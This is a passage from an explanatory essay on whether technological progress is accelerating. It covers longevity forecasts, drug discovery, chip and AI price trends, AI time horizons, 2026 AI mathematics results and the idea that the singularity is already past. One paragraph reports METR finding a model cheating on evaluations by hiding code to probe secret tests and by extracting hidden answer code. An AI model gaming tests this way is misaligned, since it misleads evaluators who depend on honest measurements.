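Oeppen and Vaupel's line has not held up well either. Japanese women had the world's highest life expectancy in 2000, at 84.6 years, and a rise of a quarter of a year per year would have taken the record to almost 91 by 2025. Life expectancy for women in Hong Kong is about two years short of that. For Japanese women it was 87.45 in 2019 and 87.33 in 2025, with the pandemic in between. South Korea had seemed the best candidate to reach 90. *Future life expectancy in 35 industrialised countries*, a 2017 forecast, gave its women a 57 percent chance of passing that mark by 2030. Their life expectancy was about 86.6 in 2024, so it would have to rise by more than three years in six.

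One objection to all such figures is that yearly life expectancy describes no actual person. A pandemic or a bad flu winter lowers it, although most people alive that year go on to live long lives. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead follows real generations in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived on average 0.46 years longer than those born the year before. Most people born between 1939 and 2000 are still alive, so the paper forecasts their remaining deaths, using six methods. All six give smaller gains, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year. At that pace, someone born in 2000 would still live 13 to 18 years longer on average than someone born in 1939.

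Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so the team tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lives are nearly complete. The worst method underestimated their lifespans by 2.4 years on average, an error that could explain 79 percent of the slowdown it predicted for the next generations. The best method's error could explain only 13 percent of the slowdown it predicted. When the team doubled the forecast pace of improvement at every age, the yearly gain in life expectancy in Switzerland, their reference country, rose only from 0.20 to 0.32 years. More than half of the slowdown there came from children under five, whose deaths are already recorded, so it is hard to see how a future medical advance could undo that part.

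The best counterevidence comes from regions and groups within countries. Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis, commenting on Olshansky in *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy* (2024), argued that the leading groups within countries show what life expectancy is still possible. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Gains in the average region slowed sharply after 2005, but male life expectancy in each year's leading region kept rising by about three months a year through 2019.

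Two things weaken this reply. The gains were not very steady, since women in the top tenth of regions gained 60 days of life expectancy a year in the 1990s but 44 in the 2010s. The leading regions also change, and a region can rise in the ranking because of who moves there. West London went from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019, a period in which it also drew in many prosperous people, who tend to live longer wherever they settle. Bonnet and colleagues have a stronger point about the 1960s, when many experts thought that progress was over just before better treatment of heart disease restarted it.

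Their data also show a slowdown at ages 55 to 74, where death rates used to fall by about 2 percent a year but fell by 1.2 percent for men and 0.7 percent for women in the 2010s. Smoking, drinking, diet and weight strongly affect death rates at those ages. The slowdown was greater in the United States, where life expectancy was flat through the 2010s while medical care kept advancing (Abrams, Bramajo and colleagues, 2026, *Insights into US life expectancy stagnation from birth cohort mortality dynamics*). US life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, a tenth of a year above its level a decade earlier.

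Not all the years added to people's lives are healthy ones. Villavicencio, Bergeron-Boucher and Vaupel (2021) accepted in *Reply to Permanyer et al* that healthy years had grown more slowly than total years between 1990 and 2019, although Vaupel had spent his career arguing that lifespans would keep rising.

### Longevity escape velocity

Some writers expect a far larger change, "longevity escape velocity," in which medicine adds a year of remaining life for each year that passes for people who keep up with treatment. That would be four times the fastest sustained pace in the historical record, and the pace has been slowing.

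| Gain in life expectancy | Years per decade |
|---|---|
| Longest-lived women, 1840 to 2000 | 2.5 |
| Japanese women, 1989 to 2019 | 1.9 |
| Men in leading European regions, 2010s | 2.1 |
| Women in leading European regions, 2010s | 1.2 |
| Escape velocity | 10 |

An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years of age, which means it rises about 9 percent with each year. To cancel that rise, medicine would have to cut the risk at every age by about 8 percent each year. A 60-year-old with a 1 percent risk would then keep that risk indefinitely and could expect to live another century. The yearly declines that Bonnet and colleagues report for ages 55 to 74 are about one-seventh of the required 8 percent for men and one-twelfth for women.

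Life expectancy at birth has once before risen by more than a year in a single year. Andrade and colleagues calculate that people born in 1902 lived on average 1.08 years longer than those born in 1901. Much of that gain came from more small children surviving, and it did not bring anyone closer to escaping old age.

Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, made the idea popular. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) agreed with the bioethicist Leon Kass, a critic of life extension, that modest success in science often leads to much more, and disagreed with scientists who promised a gain of only perhaps 30 percent. His wider argument treats ageing as accumulated damage. For example, a therapy might repair enough damage to give a 60-year-old the body of a 40-year-old. It would miss the most stubborn kinds, so the patient would grow old again, but this would take about 20 years, and in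 that time researchers could improve the therapy. They would not need to solve ageing all at once, as long as each improved version arrived before the last one wore off.

The idea requires only a steady rate above a threshold, not a mathematical singularity. It also requires a first therapy that works, and the evidence for one comes from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives, lists the main results: silencing one gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm, and clearing out worn-out cells or resetting chemical marks on DNA also lengthened animals' lives. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that animals show no fixed limit and that doctors have never tried to slow human ageing, only to treat its diseases one at a time.

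Against this, Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, studied the age at which death rates in different populations converge. In countries with good records it is between 95 and 100, as it was more than thirty years ago, although far fewer people now die young. The oldest documented person, Jeanne Calment, died at 122 in 1997, and nobody since has come within three years of her age. This evidence comes from a time without drugs against ageing, so it can't refute de Grey. But it shows that medicine has so far succeeded without much changing the ageing process, so the first therapy against ageing would have to be a new kind of success.

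Testing a drug meant to slow ageing would take years. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have wanted to give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 people in their late sixties and seventies for six years to see whether it delays the diseases of old age. A decade later they still didn't have enough money for the trial.

### Fewer drugs per dollar

Drug research has produced less and less for each dollar spent. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues counted the new drugs that American regulators had approved for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They named the trend Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, in contrast to Moore's law, the steady doubling in chips. The decline happened even as reading DNA and screening chemicals became far cheaper.

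Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes. A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Regulators ask for more proof after each scandal and seldom relax the requirements later. Companies with money from past successes hired too many people. Researchers replaced older methods, such as testing chemicals directly on animals, with screening huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, which speeds up that step but may pick worse drugs.

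The last cause is the most interesting for anyone hoping for acceleration, because it means one step can become thousands of times cheaper while the whole process gets worse. Testing more molecules doesn't help if the bottleneck is knowing which protein to target.

The decline stopped in about 2010. Scannell, Michael Ringel and others attribute this partly to better genetic information about which targets matter, and partly to a move into rare diseases, where trials are smaller and competitors fewer. Half of the 50 new drugs that American regulators approved in 2024 were for rare diseases. The number of new drugs is a poor guide to gains in length of life. Semaglutide counts as one new drug, but in a trial of 17,600 overweight people with heart disease it cut deaths by about a fifth. If any recent drug can restart progress at ages 55 to 74, it is probably semaglutide or a related drug.

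### What AI has changed

AI's clearest success is in the first step. Over half a century, laboratories worked out the shapes of about 200,000 proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then predicted the shapes of some 200 million, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AI has since been used to design new proteins. In "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, about 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets, and there were signs of binding for all five target proteins. Specialised models still supplied some of the sequences and helped choose candidates.

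Eleven percent is below the 19 percent that RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported in 2023 on different targets. Before such programs existed, researchers often tested thousands of designs to find one that worked. A general-purpose model can now do the job of a specialised program. To become a useful drug, a design that binds its target must also survive in the body, reach the right tissue, avoid acting on anything else and make sick people better.

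Insilico Medicine, a company founded in 2014, has gone furthest with a drug for which AI proposed both the target and the molecule. The drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a trial of 71 Chinese patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The high-dose group had only 18 people, so the result justifies a larger trial but is weak evidence that the drug works. In the same year Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its leading candidate when longer-term data failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, passed two large final-stage trials in December 2025. By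 then no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues tallied early trial results for AI-discovered molecules. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, compared with a usual rate of about half. In phase 2, which tests for an effect on the disease, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with a usual 29 percent. If both rates held and later stages stayed the same, about 18 percent of drugs entering trials would reach patients, instead of 8 percent. But 4 successes in 10 could easily occur by chance even if AI made no difference in phase 2, where most drugs fail.

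AI has so far done little to shorten drug development. An American industry study covering 2011 to 2020 found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from first human trial to approval: 2.3 in phase 1, 3.6 in phase 2, 3.3 in phase 3 and 1.3 with the regulator. Discovery and laboratory work add five years, so an AI that did all of that work overnight would shorten the total by about a third. The Covid vaccines are the extreme case, because almost the entire wait was for testing. Moderna settled its design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and the first approvals came that December.

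### Amodei's compressed century

The Covid vaccines also show that testing can go quickly, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, based part of a forecast on them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress into 5 to 10. He expected cures or prevention for most cancers and infections, and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. If life expectancy kept rising in proportion to biomedical progress, a tenfold speed-up would raise the old gain of a quarter of a year per year to two and a half, well past the escape velocity of one year per year.

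He argues that most progress comes from a few breakthroughs, such as gene editing and mRNA vaccines, which happen perhaps once a year. He sees no reason why millions of AI researchers could not make ten times as many. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and proving a small effect takes many patients and many years, while a very large effect can be proven quickly.

There is some evidence that medical progress has sped up, but the best recent example is mixed. In a trial that was stopped early, in 2024, none of the more than 2,000 young African women who received lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, caught HIV. The trial had begun in 2021 and American approval came in June 2025, so the last stage alone took four years. Doctors in Philadelphia moved much faster in 2025, designing, making and delivering a gene-editing treatment for a baby with a deadly liver disorder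 in about six months. But they were treating one patient, whose alternative was probably death or a transplant, and the regulator was willing to hurry.

Two years on, the usual indicators have not improved. American regulators approved 46 new drugs in 2025, fewer than the 50 of 2024 or the record 59 of 2018. This is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because most drugs approved in 2025 began trials before 2020, and because his forecast period starts when "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026. If it starts in 2026, the period ends between 2031 and 2036. A drug that enters its first human trial this month and takes the usual time will reach patients in mid-2037, after that period ends.

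## Has computing kept accelerating, and what can it now do?

Computing has improved faster, and for longer, than almost anything else people make, so it is the best place to look for acceleration. But the price of a calculation has halved about every year and a half to two years since the 1940s, and this steady exponential growth fails the acceleration test. The evidence for acceleration comes from the last few years of AI, especially in mathematics in 2026.

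The amount of calculation a chip can do, the cost of reaching a fixed score on an AI test, and the abilities of the best AI change at different speeds and for different reasons, though people often treat them as one trend.

### Moore's law

In 1965 the cost per component on a chip was lowest when the chip held about 50 components. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, noted that this number had been doubling every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, this has held reasonably well since, though Moore often objected to people calling it a law.

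Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors (tiny electronic switches) in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip had 208 billion in 2024. The count doubled 26 times in 53 years, or once every two years, a little slower than the 18 months in Smil's list. Blackwell is two pieces of silicon joined together, but counting only one removes just one doubling.

Moore's law held partly because the industry planned for it. A new generation of chips needs new light sources, lenses, chemicals and testing machines from many suppliers, and none of them is any use until all are ready. From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers published shared roadmaps setting out what each supplier had to deliver and when. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too. Keeping up this pace was expensive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling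 the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

### Faster processors, then more of them

Moore counted the components on a chip, and for about 30 years clock speed rose along with them. Intel's processors went from 0.74 megahertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 5,000 times as many cycles a second. As transistors shrank, engineers could lower their voltage, so a chip could switch faster without getting hotter. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, because very small transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. The fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 gigahertz.

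The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson measured how this affected the speed of a single processor, which grew 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, 23 percent a year until 2011, 12 percent until 2015 and about 3.5 percent after that. The doubling time rose from 20 months to 20 years.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put many processors side by side. That helps only with work that splits into independent parts. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, even an unlimited number of processors can make it at most ten times faster. Most ordinary software has such bottlenecks. Modern AI has few, because it consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can work out each entry of the result separately. Graphics chips, which companies such as Nvidia had designed to colour millions of pixels at once, suited this work well.

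Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2023 that the company's chips had become about 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years. He credited a factor of 16 to storing numbers with fewer digits, 12.5 to better instructions, 2 to skipping zeros and only 2.5 to smaller transistors. The largest gain is hard to repeat because numbers already cut from 32 binary digits to eight or four have few left to remove.

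Computation became hundreds of billions of times cheaper in the 60 years from 1940, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. At that rate, the price halves about every 19 months. Epoch's series ends in 2001, but a rough calculation extends it to 2022. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, cost about $8 million in today's money in 1946 and did 5,000 additions a second. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2022 and can do about 67 trillion simple operations a second. A dollar therefore bought about 3.6 trillion times as much arithmetic in 2022 as in 1946, which means the price halved about every 22 months.

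These figures are too rough to separate 19 months from 22, but they don't show the fall speeding up. The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of calculation back to clerks working by hand and found one clear acceleration, a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Kurzweil sees the whole series, from mechanical calculators to microchips, as an example of a wider "law of accelerating returns".

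### The price of a fixed score

AI prices are falling much faster than computing prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They call this six times faster than computation, meaning that AI's price halves about six times while the price of computation halves once. Converting all their comparisons in the same way gives these halving times.

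| What became cheaper | Price halves about every |
|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 13 months |
| Computation | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 5 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 15 years |

Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could score 75 percent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The exam has 198 questions, so the cost of the whole exam fell from about $59 to 8 cents. Using unrounded prices, Roodman and Bye calculate a 725-fold fall.

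That works out at about 80-fold a year, far above their average of 13-fold, because the price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. It falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. The fall in price slows for any one level of ability, but the average stays high because models keep reaching new levels.

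If the price of chips halves every 22 months, chips account for about a 1.5-fold fall each year. The remaining ninefold fall has to come from better software, smaller models and lower profit margins. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so prices may be below cost. This could affect the level of prices a good deal but the trend much less. A company that began charging half of what its service cost would produce a one-time drop equal to about three months of the overall decline.

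Two other doubts are harder to settle. Companies can train their models to do well on famous tests, and the rate depends on the test chosen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of a 24.5-fold yearly fall for one set of mathematics problems but only a 3.2-fold fall for another.

New AI abilities can be expensive to develop even as old ones get cheaper to use. The cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch figures in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

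### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of what the strongest AI models can do is METR's "50 percent time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the work takes a person, and the model may finish it much sooner.

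Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last is from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months or less |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
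| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | about 16 hours | too uncertain |

The lower rows suggest acceleration, but the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The horizon's doubling time would be eight months, slower than before, if the true figure was 5 hours, and six weeks if it was 66.

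Cheating on tests is now a problem too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model the group had tested in the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted such runs that the number meant little. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

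The change of pace is clearer over longer periods. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, or doubling times of roughly eight months and then four. Higher spending on each task does not seem to explain the speedup, since Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found a doubling time of about three months under every cap it set on a model's cost relative to a person's.

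### Mathematics in 2026

Progress in mathematics can be counted, since an open problem is either solved or not. From January 2024 to August 2025, the website that tracks the problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine (2026). That is between five and six a month, though some of the solutions were old ones that people had only just noticed.

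On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. A week later human researchers used the same technique to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports. In September an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

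On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 long-standing maths problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company gave its agents 4,000 problems, so they solved about 9 percent. The average solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, adds that OpenAI mostly used a single prompt, which told the model to solve the problem even if it was open.

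A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, except some obvious ones, lie on a single line. If so, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in about six weeks. He chose the general approach and Claude developed much of the argument. Near the end, Claude was "far outpac[ing]" him, he wrote in the announcement, which thezvi reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

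The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that all 175,187 files worked, that the theorem was the one Riemann had proposed, and that the proof rested on no extra assumptions. Nobody, including Alpöge, understands all of it yet. Few had expected AI to prove the hypothesis so soon. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

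The October results range from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, so they are unlikely to be just a few lucky cases. By the ranking that thezvi cites, they include 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, or 18 percent. OpenAI's agents produced all of them within weeks, according to Hindustan Times, whereas Erdős problems were being solved at a rate of five or six a month until August 2025. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

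AI is good at more than finding counterexamples, which require only one clever construction. The unit distance result was a counterexample, but the Riemann proof had to cover infinitely many zeros.

This is the clearest acceleration in any of the records so far, but it can't continue because the list of problems is fixed. Five more releases like October's would use up the rest of the top 500.

### Exponential or faster?

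The answer is fairly simple for chips and prices, because calculations and dollars have fixed units. Both have followed exponentials, one much steeper than the other.

Ability has no such unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts it with temperature. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, but nobody knows whether going from 50 to 60 percent on a test is a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 80 to 90. Tests can show which model is better but not how much better, so they cannot show whether ability is growing exponentially.

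The choice of measure can even determine the shape of the curve. A percentage stops at 100, so every test score must eventually level off in an S-curve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Later models can hardly improve on those scores, however able they are.

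Time horizons can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI became as reliable as a skilled person on software tasks of every length. Its success rate would never fall to one half, so its time horizon would be infinite. The curve would have reached a mathematical singularity on a definite date, though the AI was only as good as a competent programmer. An upward bend in the curve on METR's chart may therefore reflect the choice of unit as much as progress in the models.

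The evidence that growth in time horizons has sped up is also consistent with a single change of pace around 2024. The LessWrong post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies could expand it very quickly while it was a small part of training budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

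Budgets have limits as well. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Three more years at that rate would raise its annual spending from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion, roughly Italy's annual economic output. Progress could continue after spending levels off, since software also improves, but without one of its main causes.

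### From scores to daily life

A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of 16-hour tasks. Whether that matters depends on how easily someone can spot the failures. OpenAI's October release was a major success even though its agents failed on nine problems in ten, because failed attempts did little harm and mathematicians have ways to check a proof. An accountant with the same failure rate would soon lose clients, because they can't tell which books are wrong without redoing the work.

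Lee makes a similar point about the tests themselves, which use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, people often have to figure out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and change their aims halfway through, and they may disagree about whether the result was good.

Tests on real work give lower scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's results with a paid professional's. When the test first came out, the best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent.

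Averages don't show how uneven these abilities are. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. With no public instructions available, the model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games on its first try. Mollick calls such systems "jagged" because they still fall well behind people on parts of many tasks. He judged them only on work done at a computer, which leaves out most of what people do in most jobs.

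Some of the new mathematics may never affect daily life. One of the October results concerns multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which takes up most of an AI chip's time. The method taught in schools needs about n³ multiplications for two grids with n rows and n columns, while the number needed by the new method grows only as n to the power 2.25. Leaving out a fixed multiplier, that means about 180 times fewer multiplications for grids with 1,000 rows and columns, but the multiplier is usually enormous in methods of this kind. thezvi quotes a comment that nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

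Physical work is slower still. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in six weeks, while Insilico's small lung trial had to treat patients for twelve weeks before anyone could tell whether their breathing had improved.

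## Did the great break in living conditions already happen?

Computers have improved much faster than daily life has changed, and some writers say this is because the big change in daily life has already happened. The evidence mostly supports them for Americans. Between about 1870 and 1970, ordinary American families changed how they lit their homes, got water, cooked, travelled and raised children more than in any other century on record. Most families in Asia and Africa began the same change later, and many are still going through it.

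### The case for a past singularity

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) made the argument in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. The singularity has happened, he wrote, under the name of the industrial revolution, and it was "over by the close of 1918". He lists six things that people expect of a singularity and ticks off each one:

- Technology grew exponentially, yet so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it.
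- Human life changed in a disorienting way, including people's surroundings, mentality and social organisation.
- The old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced a fusion with machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems arose for processing information and controlling people. Shalizi means the market and modern bureaucracy.
- Those systems kept spreading until they covered more and more of the world.

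The last two points are the most original, because they offer a substitute for the superhuman intelligence that Vinge expected. Shalizi says markets and bureaucracies calculate without pause, although they are not intelligent in the way people are. This is a good answer to Ulam, who wrote only about the mode of human life, but a weak one to Vinge, because his loop begins when a mind designs a better mind, and a price system can't do that.

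Shalizi called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion" and gave no data. The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, agreed with nearly every word and added that innovation had been slower in the past half-century than in any 50 years since the late 1700s. He said any reasonable measure would show this but named none.

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson told the same story through his mother's life. She grew up in a small town in western Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city, which her family visited once a year by overnight steamboat. Later a Ford made the trip in an hour, and it still takes an hour. She first heard the tenor Enrico Caruso on a wind-up record player, and she flew to Bisson's wedding in New York in three hours. Bisson draws this change as an S-curve that began 500 years ago with printing, rose steeply around 1900 and has since flattened. He sees newer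 devices as refinements of older ones, as the iPod is of the record player.

He also wrote that computers "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". He was wrong about that, because AI systems have since found mathematical results that no person knew. This mistake doesn't affect what he says about his mother.

In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), the economic historian Brad DeLong agrees that the singularity has already happened but splits it into two stages. From 1750 to 1870, the British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities. From 1870 to 2010, the richest countries set the patterns that everyone else is likely to follow. He argues that before about 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the start, so historians could treat it as background. DeLong calls the new world "half-made". He estimated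 in 2013 that at least a quarter of the world's people lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, and that only a tenth lived in countries with average incomes above $20,000 a year.

Shalizi and DeLong disagree by almost a century about when the great break in living conditions ended. By 1918 inventors had produced electric light, cars and aeroplanes, but most families did not yet have them. Living conditions changed when families got them, which favours DeLong's later date.

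### Nordmann and his grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity*, Alfred Nordmann (2008), a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, argues that change has slowed since his grandparents' time, though he does not say that the singularity has already happened. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, could name the information age and the birth-control pill as changes of similar weight. He also watched men walk on the Moon, "with little to come of it".

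Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made a similar comparison in a review that Econlib quotes. He wrote that his grandmother would have been lost in the home of her girlhood, whereas he would miss relatively little in his own childhood home.

Nordmann's comparison has two faults. He was about 52 when he wrote, so he compared half a century of his own life with some eighty years of hers. He also claimed that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", but the age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had by then fallen by more than two-thirds since 1950.

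Nordmann spends the rest of the essay attacking the reasoning of people who expect a singularity. They point to a chart of productivity that is nearly flat until 1750 and then shoots up. Nordmann says this shows the spread of capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, which is not the same as technical progress. He also says they apply Moore's law to fields where it has no basis. In 2002 a person could send a computer 2 bits a minute by brain signals, and by 2006 the rate was 40 bits, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann thought the effort of concentrating on each bit would prevent it. In 2023, three years after the predicted date, two Californian teams decoded the attempted speech of paralysed patients at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the normal speed, so Nordmann was wrong about the obstacle.

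He blames the popularity of the idea partly on how scientists now work. Large projects need people from many fields, who have to take one another's claims on trust, so nobody has much reason to challenge an extravagant one.

### Inside an American home

Personal stories vary with the teller, but Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has assembled a much fuller record for the United States. Gordon (2016), in *The end of economic growth*, calls 1870 to 1970 the "special century". He credits it to a cluster of inventions from the late 1800s, above all electricity, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing.

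In 1870 more than half of American men worked on farms. Most working-class families bathed in a tub in the kitchen, with water that someone had carried in and heated, and some people bathed once a month. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) cites an 1880s survey which found that the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water, or about 190 pounds a day. Bedrooms had no heating, and people took warm bricks to bed. Window screens did not exist, so in summer flies moved freely between the animals outside and the dinner table. In the cities, horses dropped 5 to 10 tons of manure per square mile every day.

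By 1940 nearly all homes in American towns had electricity, and 94 percent had water and sewer pipes. Nationally, 80 percent of homes had electric light, 70 percent had running water and 60 percent had flush toilets, according to figures that The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, takes from Gordon's book.

The table describes an ordinary household at four dates. The plumbing figures for later years come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*, and the heating figures come from EPRINC, an energy research group. The 1870 figure for infant deaths covers only white families, so the true national rate was probably higher.

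| | 1870 | 1940 | 1970 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Candles, oil lamps | Electric in 80% of homes | Electric | Electric, cheaper to run |
| Water | Carried in by hand | Piped into 70% | Full plumbing in about 93% | Full plumbing in over 99% |
| Heating | One fire or stove | Coal or wood in 78% | Gas or oil in 81% | Gas or electricity in about 87% |
| Food | Preserved at home, no refrigerator | Refrigerator in 56% of town homes | Refrigerator and freezer | Also a microwave and more variety |
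| Housework | Scrub board, hearth or iron stove | Gas stove, some washing machines | Washing machine, vacuum cleaner | Similar machines, men do more |
| Travel | Foot, horse, train between cities | Car, train | Car, jet | Car, jet, a few driverless taxis |
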